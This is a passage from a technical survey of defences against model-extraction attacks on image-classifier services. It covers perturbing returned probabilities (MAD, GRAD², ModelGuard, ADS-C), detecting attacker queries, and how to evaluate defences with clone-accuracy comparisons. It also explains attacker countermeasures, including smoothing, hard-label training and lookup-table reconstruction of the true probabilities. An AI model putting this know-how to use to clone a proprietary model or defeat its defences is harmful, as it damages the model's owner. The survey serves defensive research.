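The total change in the probabilities can be at most 2.0, when the defence moves all the probability from some classes to others. Replacing the top class takes a total change at least as large as the gap between the two highest probabilities. Here that gap is 0.5, so the top class can't change under a smaller budget. For an unsure answer such as (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), any budget above 0.05 is enough to change it. A budget alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the top class stays the same, and *ModelGuard*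 (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate rule that it must not change.

They also tested how the budget affects one practical use of the probabilities, recognising pictures that don't belong to any of the victim's classes. The customer treats a low top probability as a warning. The score is the chance that a random in-distribution picture gets a higher top probability than a random out-of-distribution one, so guessing scores 0.5. With their defence ModelGuard-S, the score stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 for budgets up to 1.5. With hard labels the score is always 0.5, because every answer looks equally certain.

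Results also depend on whose answers the researchers measure. Tang and colleagues report the largest change that each defence made to the answers the attacker received. This penalises a defence that changes answers only for unfamiliar pictures. One such defence, Adaptive Misinformation, made changes of 1.88 to 2.00 on this measure but reduced the victim's test accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. The average change in answers for ordinary customers' pictures would be a better guide to what those customers lose.

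### Why one pair of numbers is not enough

Most defences can be made stronger by changing a setting, but this makes the service worse for honest customers. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tests an attack against two defences at several settings, and the victim's accuracy ranges from 91.56% down to 85.14%. A paper that reports one utility figure and one clone accuracy shows the defence at only one setting.

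Suppose two papers each test a defence on a victim model with 80% accuracy. The first reports a victim at 79% and a clone at 60%, and the second reports a victim at 77% and a clone at 45%. The second defence lowers the clone's accuracy much more, but honest customers lose three points of accuracy instead of one. If the second defence were adjusted to keep the victim at 79% and its clone then reached 66%, a company that can accept losing only one point should choose the first defence.

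Defences can be compared by running each one at many settings and plotting utility against clone accuracy. One defence is better than another if its clone accuracy is lower at every level of utility. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much utility the company will give up. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, formalise this as minimising clone accuracy subject to $\mathrm{Acc}(D) \ge T$, where $T$ is the minimum utility. Their curves also show, as a single pair of values might not, that with MAD, an earlier output perturbation, the victim's accuracy fell to 0% at the strongest settings while the clone's stayed close to 50% on two of the datasets.

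Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, likewise propose comparing defences only at equal utility loss, which they define as the average difference between returned and original answers. Tang and colleagues aim for this in their main comparison by setting a budget of 1.0 for changes to the answers and requiring the top class to stay the same. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reuses their protocol. However, the utility losses are only approximately equal. Adaptive Misinformation broke both limits, returning hard labels changed answers by up to 1.99, and rounding the probabilities to one decimal place used only 0.43 of the budget on CIFAR-10.

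Each curve also holds for only one attack and one query budget. A defence that ruins a clone after 1,000 queries may only delay the attacker, who succeeds with 10,000. The language-model benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs four of its six attacks with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

### Detectors and running cost

A detector needs different measures because it decides whether queries or accounts look suspicious:

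$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{attacks not flagged}}{\text{all attacks}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{honest customers flagged}}{\text{all honest customers}}$$

Both rates depend on a threshold, and lowering one usually raises the other. (Kariyappa and Qureshi write that lowering their detector's threshold catches more out-of-distribution queries. By their own formula, raising it does.)

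Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers and ten of them are attackers. A detector that catches nine attackers and has a false-alarm rate of 1% also flags about 100 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts then belong to honest customers, so the company could not reasonably close them all automatically.

The third measure is the number of queries an attacker can send before the detector reacts. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a monitoring defence that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. How much this protects the model depends on how good a clone the attacker can train by then and how many accounts the attacker has. With 230 accounts and 100 queries each, an attacker could still send the 23,000 pictures used in the earlier bird experiment. Evaluations should therefore report the clone's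 accuracy at cut-off alongside the detection rate.

Liu and colleagues calibrate their detectors on batches of ordinary queries, then test them on other ordinary batches and on attack batches of the same size. If the attack batches were larger, a detector could seem to recognise attacks only because it had more evidence. The benchmark reports detection and clone quality side by side, without combining them into an overall score.

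Finally, a defence should add little response time, computation or memory, because the company has to run it on every query, including those from honest customers. Adaptive Misinformation needs less than twice the computation of an undefended model, according to Kariyappa and Qureshi, while MAD computes gradients for each answer and needs several orders of magnitude more. Detectors that look for patterns across queries must also store each customer's query history.

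### Four reference points

A clone accuracy of about 55% on the bird dataset CUB200 is hard to interpret without the undefended result from the same experiment. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the best attack on ModelGuard-S reached 55.56%, which is a success for the defence because an undefended victim gave up a clone with 71.28%. In Luan and colleagues' experiments, described above, the clone reached 55.49% with no defence. The two groups used different query pictures and budgets, among other things.

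A defence is first compared with no defence, with everything else unchanged. For defences that alter responses, Liu and colleagues send the same queries, then train one new clone on the original responses and another on the altered ones, using the same training procedure. Any difference between the clones is then due to the defence, plus some random variation from training. This comparison is especially important for JBDA, whose clones are often poor even without a defence. On CUB200, its clone of Tang and colleagues' undefended victim reached 28.48%.

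Comparing a defence with *random perturbation* of the same size shows whether the defence's calculations help. Many defences calculate which change to the probabilities would most harm the clone. If random changes with the same size limit and the same top-class rule work equally well, the company can skip the computation.

Tang and colleagues leave random perturbation out of their comparison because they assume an unlimited query budget, which lets the attacker send each picture many times and average the noise away. This reason is less convincing when queries are limited. Averaging over 100 repeats shrinks independent noise by a factor of ten, but a budget of 23,000 queries then covers only 230 different pictures. The defender could also compute the noise from the picture itself, so that repeats always return the same answer.

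Even without repeated queries, training averages over similar pictures, and the structure of a perturbation can matter more than its size. *Model Privacy* gives a theoretical example in which the victim returns a number and the attacker uses k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average answer of the $k$ closest queries. If the defender adds independent noise to each answer, the noise averages out and the clone's error shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate. If the defender instead adds the same constant to every answer, at the same utility loss, the clone's error never disappears. However, an attacker with a few true answers could probably estimate the constant and subtract it, so this defence may not work against attackers who hold seed data.

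Returning only hard labels is the simplest defence a company can choose, and costs almost nothing to run. A complicated defence that returns probabilities should either leave the attacker with a worse clone than hard labels would, or offer customers something that hard labels don't.

The last reference point is *a model the attacker trains without querying the victim*. It matters most when the attacker holds labelled seed data. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker with enough labelled data of the right kind could simply train on it. The defence has no influence on that model, which sets a floor under what the attacker can achieve. Let $C_0$ be this model, $C_V$ the clone of the undefended victim and $C_D$ the clone of the defended one. The share of the attacker's gain that the defence removes is

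$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(C_V) - \mathrm{Acc}(C_D)}{\mathrm{Acc}(C_V) - \mathrm{Acc}(C_0)}$$

Suppose a defence lowers the clone's accuracy from 80% to 62%. If the attacker could have trained a model $C_0$ to 60% without the victim, the defence has removed 18 of the 20 points gained from the victim, or 90%. If $C_0$ reaches only 10%, the same defence has removed 18 of 70 points, or 26%. Lowering the clone's accuracy below that of $C_0$ gives no further protection. If the defended clone scores 45% and $C_0$ scores 60%, for example, the attacker will use $C_0$ instead. $C_0$ needs the same pre-training as the clone, because otherwise accuracy that comes from ImageNet pre-training is credited to the victim.

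An attacker with only a surrogate dataset has no species labels, so without the victim model or some hand labelling, their baseline accuracy is close to that of guessing, which is 0.5% for 200 species.

Wang and colleagues' *Model Privacy* puts the same comparison in terms of money. It asks how much it costs to build a model of a given quality by querying, and how much by collecting data independently:

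$$\text{defence strength} = \frac{\text{queries needed} \times \text{price per query}}{\text{own examples needed} \times \text{price per example}}$$

The formal definition takes the limit as the required error goes to zero. A ratio below 1 means that stealing the model is cheaper than buying labelled data. With invented numbers, 50,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each cost $50, and 6,000 labelled bird pictures at $1 each cost $6,000, so the ratio is about 0.008. A defence that forces the attacker to send ten times as many queries raises the ratio to only about 0.08.

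### Judge by the attacker's better clone

Because an attacker can discard the probabilities, a defence that returns soft labels should face at least two clones, one trained on each kind of label, and the better one should count. If the attacker holds labelled data, $C_0$ belongs in the comparison too:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^* = \max\{\mathrm{Acc}(C_{\text{soft}}),\ \mathrm{Acc}(C_{\text{hard}}),\ \mathrm{Acc}(C_0)\}$$

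Testing a hard-label clone as well as a soft-label one makes a large difference for ModelGuard-W, Tang and colleagues' other defence. Against KnockoffNets on CUB200, the soft-label clone reached 32.14%, compared with 71.28% without a defence, but the hard-label clone reached 49.10%. Hard labels from the undefended victim gave the same result, as they must, because ModelGuard-W never changes the top class. The defence should therefore be credited with a reduction of 22 points rather than 39, and returning only hard labels would have done as well against these two clones.

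An attacker without labelled bird pictures may not know which clone is better, but one with seed data can easily hold some pictures back and test the clones on them. In either case, a defender shouldn't rely on the attacker choosing the worse clone.

Measuring a defence's success requires at least two clones. An attacker who knows the defence may be able to reconstruct the original probabilities before training, and one such adaptive attack brought the clone of a victim defended by ModelGuard-W back up to 67.69%. Tang and colleagues therefore judge each defence by the strongest attack they tried, but this maximum can reflect a lucky run. In their bird results, the strongest clones of two defended victims slightly outperform the best clone of the undefended victim (71.35% and 71.61% against 71.28%), presumably because of noise. It would help to report the mean and standard deviation over several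 runs, as *Black-Box Dissector* does for its own attack over five runs.

### How comparable are published results?

A defence's success is often not measured very well. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, found that many papers didn't report how many queries an attack needed, and that few considered adaptive attackers. The 47 papers in Oliynyk and colleagues' 2025 review suggest that the reporting problems persist.

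The review groups the papers by what the attacker knows: the four kinds of data described earlier, three kinds of output (hard labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and whether the clone and victim share an architecture. This gives 24 groups, and only attacks in the same group are directly comparable. The largest group contains at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the groups contain none. Few papers defined their assumptions about the attacker explicitly, and some that did ran experiments that didn't match them.

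No measure appears in all 47 papers. The most common is the clone's accuracy, but it means little without the victim's accuracy, and papers often omit fidelity. Only 18 papers mention whether the clone was pre-trained, and 7 mention it for the victim. The choice of tasks is also narrow, with CIFAR-10 in 38 papers and the harder CIFAR-100 in 8. None of the papers used a modern architecture such as a vision transformer.

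Papers also report query budgets inconsistently. Some give the number of queries the attack needs, while others give the number the researchers allowed, and either may be unrealistic. Most experiments used 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey on deployed models in which most could not be queried at all and some allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries, although unlimited access was the second most common answer.

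Their recommendations follow from these gaps:

- Before the experiments, researchers should specify the attacker's data, the outputs, both architectures, any pre-training and the query budget, including queries spent on validation. They should check whether the attacker's data overlap with the victim's.
- During the experiments, they should compare only with attacks that make the same assumptions, report accuracy and fidelity together with the victim's accuracy, relate the number of queries to the difficulty of the task, and test what each component of an attack contributes. They should leave standard test sets intact.
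- Beyond the basic experiments, they should try the attack on real services and against suitable defences, publish code and negative results, and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly.

These rules are for evaluating attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues write that guidelines for evaluating defences still need to be developed, and point to research on adversarial examples, where testing against adaptive attacks is already standard. They also note that testing against attackers with more knowledge gives a better estimate of a defence's worst case, but most papers assume attackers who know little.

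## Can a defender spoil the copy by altering the returned probabilities?

The clone learns from the probabilities the company returns, so the most direct way to spoil it is to return slightly wrong ones, a defence called *output perturbation*. The company doesn't have to retrain the victim model or guess which customer is the rival. Kariyappa and Qureshi divide the methods into accuracy-preserving ones, which never change the top class, and accuracy-constrained ones, which may change it as long as the victim's accuracy stays above a set minimum. The difference matters most against a rival who trains on hard labels.

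### Random perturbation

The simplest method adds random noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add it to the *logits*, the raw scores that the victim model converts into probabilities. Each logit gets its own draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top class leads another class by a gap $g$, it stays ahead of that class with probability

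$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $\sigma$ equals the gap, this is 0.76. The top class has to stay ahead of all the others at once, so for 200 species its chance of surviving falls towards 1 in 200 as the noise grows. Some models have much larger gaps than others, and the same noise hurts them less. Wang and colleagues therefore measure $\sigma$ relative to each model's median gap between its top two logits, which lets a company choose the noise that produces a given loss of accuracy.

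The test used a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 25,000 pictures and an attacker who held another 25,000 from the same dataset. At the strongest setting, the noise added to the probabilities lowered the accuracy of the returned answers from 64.0% to 47.2%. It also reduced the accuracy of three clones with different architectures from 59.7–61.0% to 49.3–51.5%. All three were still more accurate than the answers they had learned from, because training averages the noise over similar pictures.

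The victim lost 16.8 points and the clones lost 8.6 to 10.8, so the noise fails the break-even rule described earlier. Wang and colleagues add noise only for accounts that a separate detector has flagged, so honest customers lose nothing unless the detector flags them by mistake.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many queries an attacker needs to average the noise away. In a second run of the same experiment, the clone's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per picture to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with sixteen, against 60.5% without a defence. Undoing the noise therefore took 400,000 queries instead of 25,000. When the victim computed its noise from the picture, sixteen repeats left the clone at 50.3%. They concede that the attacker can still send near-duplicates, each of which gets its own noise. Cropping a photograph slightly would presumably be enough to change the noise.

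Noise can also protect a service that returns only hard labels, but only by making some of them wrong. With the victim's answers again about 47% accurate, the hard-label clone fell from 60.5% to 44.9%, and a majority vote over 64 repeats of each query brought it back to 56.0%. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests a defence that randomly flips 10% of the labels returned by models that classify the nodes of a network. The paper still describes its attack as hard to defend against.

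### MAD

Random changes to the returned probabilities partly cancel out as the attacker trains the clone. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) instead calculates which change would mislead the clone most, a method called *maximising angular deviation* (MAD).

A clone trains in small steps. For each picture, the attacker works out how to adjust the clone's parameters $\theta$ so that its answer moves closer to the returned one. With the cross-entropy loss, the direction of that step is

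$$u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \, \nabla_\theta \log C_k(x) = G^\top y$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the direction that makes the clone more confident in class $k$. The step is a weighted sum of these $K$ directions, and the returned probabilities are the weights, so the company partly controls where the clone goes. MAD looks for the altered answer $y'$ that turns the step as far as possible from its true direction:

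$$\max_{y'} \; \left\| \frac{G^\top y'}{\|G^\top y'\|} - \frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k} |y'_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon$$

The altered answer must also be a set of valid probabilities. Both fractions are unit vectors, so the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \cos\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two steps.

Suppose a clone has only two parameters, and the directions for the three species are arrows of equal length at 0°, 120° and 240°. The true answer from earlier, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then produces a step at 9°. Returning (0.45, 0.2, 0.35) changes the probabilities by a total of 0.5 and turns the step by 46°. Returning (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) changes them by a total of 1.0 and turns it by 102°. A small step turned by more than 90° moves the clone away from the true answer.

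The objective has many poor local maxima, so Orekondy and colleagues use a shortcut. They try each answer that puts all the probability on one class, keep the one that turns the step furthest, and mix as much of it into the true answer as the budget allows. In the example, with a budget of 0.5, this picks the third species and returns (0.51, 0.14, 0.35), which turns the step by 44°. A variant, *MAD-argmax*, searches only among answers that leave the top class unchanged.

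All of this requires $G$, which depends on the clone's architecture and current parameters. The company can't see either, and the parameters change at every step. The clone may not even exist yet when the company answers the query, so the company computes $G$ on a stand-in network of its own. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a stand-in with fixed random parameters. They suspect this works because a network that still makes large errors gives a more useful gradient.

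Researchers defended six image classifiers against KnockoffNets, JBDA and two variants of JBDA, with 50,000 queries per attack. On handwritten digits, MAD lowered the accuracy of the KnockoffNets clone from 99.1% to 69.8% and that of the clone from one JBDA variant from 87.3% to 35.7%, while the victim model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On birds, MAD lowered the KnockoffNets clone's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's by two points.

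MAD also did much better than random noise. When Orekondy and colleagues compared the damage needed to push a clone below 70%, MAD cost the victim about one point and random noise cost it dozens. (They give a figure of 56.4% for random noise, which could be either the loss or the accuracy that remained.)

The bird result is less impressive when compared with hard labels, where the victim returns only the top class. In the same experiments, hard labels lowered the bird clone's accuracy by 23.4 points, to about 41.7%, without reducing the victim's accuracy. MAD's advantage over hard labels is clearer when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, hard labels lowered the clone's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

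Orekondy and colleagues also measured how far MAD turns the clone's steps when the defence can use the clone's real parameters. On CIFAR-10, with a budget just under 1, the average turn was 25°. The cosine of 25° is 0.91, so such a step still makes most of the progress it would have made without the defence. The average turn exceeded 90° only with the maximum budget of 2, which lets the defence replace the answer completely.

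In tests against MAD, attackers gained little from using other architectures or training algorithms, repeating queries, or repeating them with random crops and flips. Exact repeats can't help, because MAD returns the same answer every time. Training on the top class alone worked best. It entirely defeated MAD-argmax, which leaves the top class unchanged, and the clone recovered up to its full undefended accuracy. Ordinary MAD changes some top classes, so on CIFAR-10 it still kept the clone 9 points below the undefended level.

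### GRAD²

MAD is slow because it needs every row of $G$, and each row takes a separate backward pass through the stand-in network. The bird classifier would need 200 passes per query. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, avoid this by giving up on the angle. The defender chooses a direction $z$ in the clone's parameter space and returns the answer that pushes the clone furthest along it:

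$$\max_{y'} \; \langle G^\top y', z \rangle = \max_{y'} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} y'_k \, w_k, \qquad w = Gz$$

The constraints are the same as for MAD, but here each class has a fixed value $w_k$, so the objective is linear in the altered answer $y'$. MAD's objective is not linear because it divides by the length of $G^\top y'$, which depends on $y'$. With a linear objective, the defender can find the exact optimum by a simple rule, which takes up to $\varepsilon/2$ of probability in total from the classes with the lowest values and gives it all to the class with the highest value.

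In the three-species example, if $z$ points opposite to the true step, the values are −0.55, 0.20 and 0.35. With a budget of 0.5, the rule moves 0.25 of probability from the first species to the third and returns (0.45, 0.2, 0.35). This turns the step by 46°, slightly more than MAD's shortcut, which also took some probability from the second species.

The defender now needs only the product $Gz$, not $G$ itself. Standard software can compute it with two nested backward passes, which take about as much computation as three extra forward passes through the stand-in network, however many classes there are. Sorting the values adds very little computation. The reduction in computation grows with the number of classes, and Mazeika and colleagues point to language models, which can have tens or hundreds of thousands of possible next words.

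The choice of $z$ also matters, because if the defence pushes against the true step for each picture, the pushes for different pictures may cancel. The full defence, GRAD², makes the pushes add up by using the same $z$ for every picture. It uses a vector of ones, an arbitrary choice that pushes all the clone's parameters upwards.

GRAD² also uses a better stand-in, which Mazeika and colleagues train for ten passes on the attacker's queries. For simplicity, they assume the attacker sends all the queries in one batch. A real company must answer each query as it arrives and does not know which ones come from the attacker, so their results probably overstate somewhat how well the defence works.

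Mazeika and colleagues compared the methods when each was allowed to reduce the victim's accuracy by one percentage point. The attacker's images were either related to the victim's task (hand-picked ImageNet categories) or unrelated (CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100, and Caltech256 for birds). The "random" defence mixes the true answer with a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives clone accuracy in per cent, converted from their reported error rates.

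| Victim | Attacker's pictures | No defence | Random | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | related | 91.0 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | unrelated | 89.8 | 87.8 | 84.9 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | related | 64.5 | 61.5 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | unrelated | 55.5 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 44.8 |
| 200 bird species | related | 59.7 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 200 bird species | unrelated | 58.7 | 46.2 | 44.6 | 42.1 |

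GRAD² produced the worst clone in every row, but on the bird task much of its effect doesn't depend on the calculation. With unrelated pictures, it lowered the clone's accuracy by 16.6 points, while random changes lowered it by 12.5. When the victim was allowed to lose five points, random changes did about as well as GRAD² on this task (clone accuracy of 34.9% against 34.8%) and better than MAD (37.9%). The calculation made much more difference on CIFAR-10.

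Small changes to the probabilities achieved little with any method. When GRAD² changed answers by an average of 0.1, the attacker's clones stayed within two points of clones made from an undefended model in all six settings.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained clones on only the top class of GRAD²'s altered answers, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with unrelated pictures. These clones did worse than soft-label clones at most settings, but held up better when the defence was aggressive. GRAD² can change the top class, so using only that class does not necessarily undo the defence. Their main experiments do not test an attacker who tries to reconstruct the true probabilities.

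### Can the attacker reconstruct the true probabilities?

Suppose a rival knows that the company moves 0.25 from the most probable species to the least probable one. When the rival receives (0.45, 0.2, 0.35), it can move 0.25 back and recover (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) exactly, so the perturbation gives no protection.

In general, several true answers may lead to the same altered one. The best guess, in the sense of the smallest expected squared error, is then the average of all of them, weighted by how likely each is:

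$$\tilde{y} = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid y'\,]$$

Tang and colleagues tested several ways to approximate this average. In the most direct one, the attacker makes up many plausible true answers, runs the known defence on each, and stores the pairs in a table. For every answer the company returns, the attacker looks up the entries with a matching altered answer and averages their true answers. Another attack, D-DAE, trains a small network to turn altered answers back into true ones. Its training examples come from models the attacker trained on public data. D-DAE+ trains the same kind of network on the lookup table instead.

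An attacker can also try to cancel the defender's alterations without knowing how the defence works. The attacker sends a few randomly cropped or flipped copies of each picture and averages the answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) uses this *smoothing attack* as its example of how attackers get around perturbation.

### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard for attackers who try to reconstruct the original probabilities from the altered ones. The defender wants the reconstructed probabilities to be as far as possible from the originals, within a perturbation budget and without changing the top class. This is difficult because the defender doesn't know how the attacker will reconstruct them.

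ModelGuard-W ignores the problem and assumes that the attacker trains on the altered answers as they are. It then solves

$$\min_{y'} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} y'_k \log y_k$$

under the two constraints. The logarithm is most negative for the classes that the victim considers least likely, so the method moves as much probability as it can towards them. Like gradient redirection, this is a linear problem, but it needs no stand-in network. For the three species and a budget of 0.5, the solution is again (0.45, 0.2, 0.35), which is the answer the rival has just reversed.

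ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible reconstruction. Let $Y$ be the true answers to $N$ queries, $Y'$ the altered ones and $\tilde{Y}$ the attacker's reconstruction. Tang and colleagues prove that, for any method of reconstruction,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{Y} - Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NK}{2\pi e}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NK}\, h(Y \mid Y')\right)$$

$h(Y \mid Y')$ is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true answers remain after the attacker sees the altered ones. The more uncertainty remains, the larger the attacker's error must be. Strictly, the entropy should cover only $K-1$ of the probabilities in each answer, because they sum to 1 and the bound would otherwise be zero. Maximising this entropy is the same as minimising the *mutual information* between the true and altered answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

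ModelGuard-S returns the same answer for many different pictures. It keeps an ordered list of representative answers for each top class. For each query, it returns the first representative on the list that lies within the budget of the true answer. If there is none, it adds the true answer to the end of the list and returns that.

Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the list for the first species contains only (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the true answer for a picture is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), it is 0.4 away from the listed answer, so the customer gets (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the true answer is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), it is 0.6 away, so it is added to the list as the second representative and the customer gets the true answer. An attacker who sees (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) can't tell which of the nearby answers was the real one.

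The order of the list protects against repeated queries because the answer to a given picture never changes. If the defence always returned the nearest representative, the answer for (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) would switch to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) once that entry existed, revealing that the true answer lies between the two. Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 pictures twice to a defence with the nearest-representative rule, and between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the victim. For the bird model, averaging the two rounds reduced the reconstruction error on the changed answers from 0.205 to 0.142.

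#### How the defences held up

Tang and colleagues compared the defences on four victim models, using 50,000 general photographs as KnockoffNets queries. They applied the utility limits described earlier, so MAD could not change the top class either. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of clones of the bird classifier, with a column for each way the attacker treated the returned answers before training.

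| Defence | Nothing | Kept only the top class | Smoothing | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.28 | 49.10 | 66.08 | 71.28 | 71.28 | 71.28 |
| MAD | 49.90 | 49.10 | 48.84 | 60.94 | 69.16 | 71.16 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.27 | 49.10 | 59.27 | 46.10 | 63.91 | 66.33 |
| Hard labels only | 49.10 | 49.10 | 53.33 | 48.88 | 29.01 | 33.76 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14 | 49.10 | 29.77 | 23.11 | 58.97 | 67.69 |
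| ModelGuard-S | 52.97 | 49.10 | 52.36 | 45.51 | 53.07 | 55.56 |

MAD and ModelGuard-W withstood smoothing but not the lookup table, which brought the clone of the MAD-defended model almost back to the undefended level. ModelGuard-S and hard labels withstood every countermeasure reasonably well, because both discard information that the attacker cannot recover by calculation. Smoothing still helped the attacker against hard labels, because the top class sometimes differs between crops of the same picture, and averaging these answers gives a rough set of probabilities.

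The lookup table attack was very strong, perhaps unrealistically so. To keep the table to a manageable size, Tang and colleagues filled it with random variations on the victim's unaltered answers. A real attacker wouldn't have those answers, although the attacker in their test did not know which answer belonged to which picture. They also assumed that the attacker can reproduce the defence exactly. For MAD, this would include the random parameters of the stand-in network, which a company could keep secret.

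D-DAE, which needs no such table, was much weaker. Against MAD, it brought the bird clone back to only 60.94%. Against ModelGuard-W, the clone was worse with D-DAE than without any reconstruction, for all four victims. The table-based attack therefore shows how badly these defences can fail, but a typical attacker would probably recover less.

The next table gives the strongest KnockoffNets clone for each victim and defence, again in per cent.

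| Victim | None | MAD | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 83.00 | 82.80 | 80.83 | 75.17 | 75.81 |
| 200 bird species | 71.28 | 71.16 | 67.69 | 55.56 | 53.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96 | 65.25 | 62.54 | 59.74 | 61.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86 | 87.20 | 85.63 | 85.36 | 86.16 |

ModelGuard-S and hard labels were never more than 2.3 points apart, so a company that doesn't need to return probabilities gains almost nothing from ModelGuard-S. Its advantage is that customers still get usable probabilities, altered by no more than a known amount. It also takes little compute because it only compares each answer with a list, whereas MAD and ModelGuard-W both noticeably slowed the service in Tang and colleagues' tests.

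The ranking changes for attackers with seed data. When Tang and colleagues tested a variant of JBDA with 1,000 seed pictures, ModelGuard-W left the attacker with a worse clone than ModelGuard-S on all four victims, even under the attacker's strongest countermeasure. The difference was largest for the victim that classifies 256 kinds of object, where the best clone reached 29.86% against ModelGuard-W and 43.33% against ModelGuard-S, compared with 63.16% without a defence. With JBDA, altered answers may also make the attacker's later queries worse. This is not a strong reason to prefer ModelGuard-W, because an attacker who can use KnockoffNets instead gets a far better clone.

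### What a defence gains by never changing the top class

Ullah and Khojasteh return to the idea of calculating the most harmful change, under their rule that the top class must stay the same. Their defence, ADS-C, gives every class a score $\Delta_k$, which estimates how much a small stand-in network would suffer from learning that class $k$ is slightly more likely for this picture. The company then returns

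$$y'_k \propto y_k \, e^{\lambda \Delta_k}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Two fixed copies of the stand-in, with slightly different parameters, provide the scores, so a query needs only two extra forward passes through a small network.

With the same $\lambda$ for every picture, the defence harmed the victim more than the clone. On CIFAR-100, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the victim lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the clone 5.9. The top class changes first for pictures where the victim's highest probabilities were nearly equal. The customer then gets a wrong answer, but the probabilities have barely moved, so the clone is hardly affected. ADS-C instead computes for each picture the largest $\lambda$, up to a chosen limit, that keeps the top class in place by a small margin. The victim then loses no accuracy, while the soft-label clone loses 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10.

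These losses largely disappear if the attacker uses the better of a soft-label clone and a hard-label clone. Ullah and Khojasteh report that the soft-label clone was 17.1 points below the hard-label clone on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points below it on CIFAR-10. If these figures come from the same settings as the losses, as they seem to, the hard-label clone was within half a point of the undefended soft-label clone on both datasets.

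A defence that leaves the top class unchanged can remove at most the advantage of soft labels over hard ones. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, it was 22 points for birds but only 4 for CIFAR-10. The number of classes seems to matter a lot, although ADS-C's CIFAR-100 result suggests that it isn't the only factor. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker queried with in-distribution data, which may make the probabilities less important.

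Altering the probabilities can help the attacker. When Ullah and Khojasteh flattened them without adding any harmful scores, the CIFAR-100 copy improved by 4.7 points. The victim model's original outputs put nearly all the probability on one class, so they revealed little about which classes the model treated as similar. Flattening made the small probabilities on the other classes visible.

The alternative is to return some wrong top classes, which can also hurt honest customers. *D-ADD* argues that defences that alter everyone's answers provide limited protection, because they must keep the changes small to spare honest customers. It combines random changes with a detector, so that the company can give badly wrong answers to suspicious queries and correct answers to the rest.

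## Can a defender recognise the attacker's queries?

The company can reserve wrong answers for the rival only if it recognises the rival's queries. A detector turns differences between those queries and honest customers' pictures into a score, either for each picture or for everything an account has recently sent.

### Adaptive Misinformation

The score that takes the least compute is the victim model's top probability. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a CIFAR-10 classifier usually returned a high top probability for test images and a lower one for KnockoffNets and JBDA queries. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, treats a query as unfamiliar unless the top probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

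Classifiers can also be confident about pictures unlike anything in their training data. To reduce this, Kariyappa and Qureshi use *outlier exposure*, which means also training the victim on unrelated pictures for which the correct answer is an equal probability for every class. The company has to choose these pictures without knowing what the rival will send. For a classifier of 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17), Kariyappa and Qureshi used indoor scenes, while their attacker queried with ImageNet photographs.

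Unfamiliar queries get their answers from a second network, the *misinformation model* $M$. It trains on the company's own labelled pictures, but its loss for a picture $x$ of species $s$ is $-\log(1 - M_s(x))$, which is small when the correct species gets little probability. The defence then blends the two models' answers:

$$D(x) = (1-\alpha)\,V(x) + \alpha\,M(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu(\max_k V_k(x) - \tau)}}$$

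Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000. Suppose there are three species and $\tau$ is 0.6.

- For a clear photograph of a house sparrow, the victim's answer is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The exponent is 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, so $\alpha$ is practically 0 and the customer gets the victim's answer.
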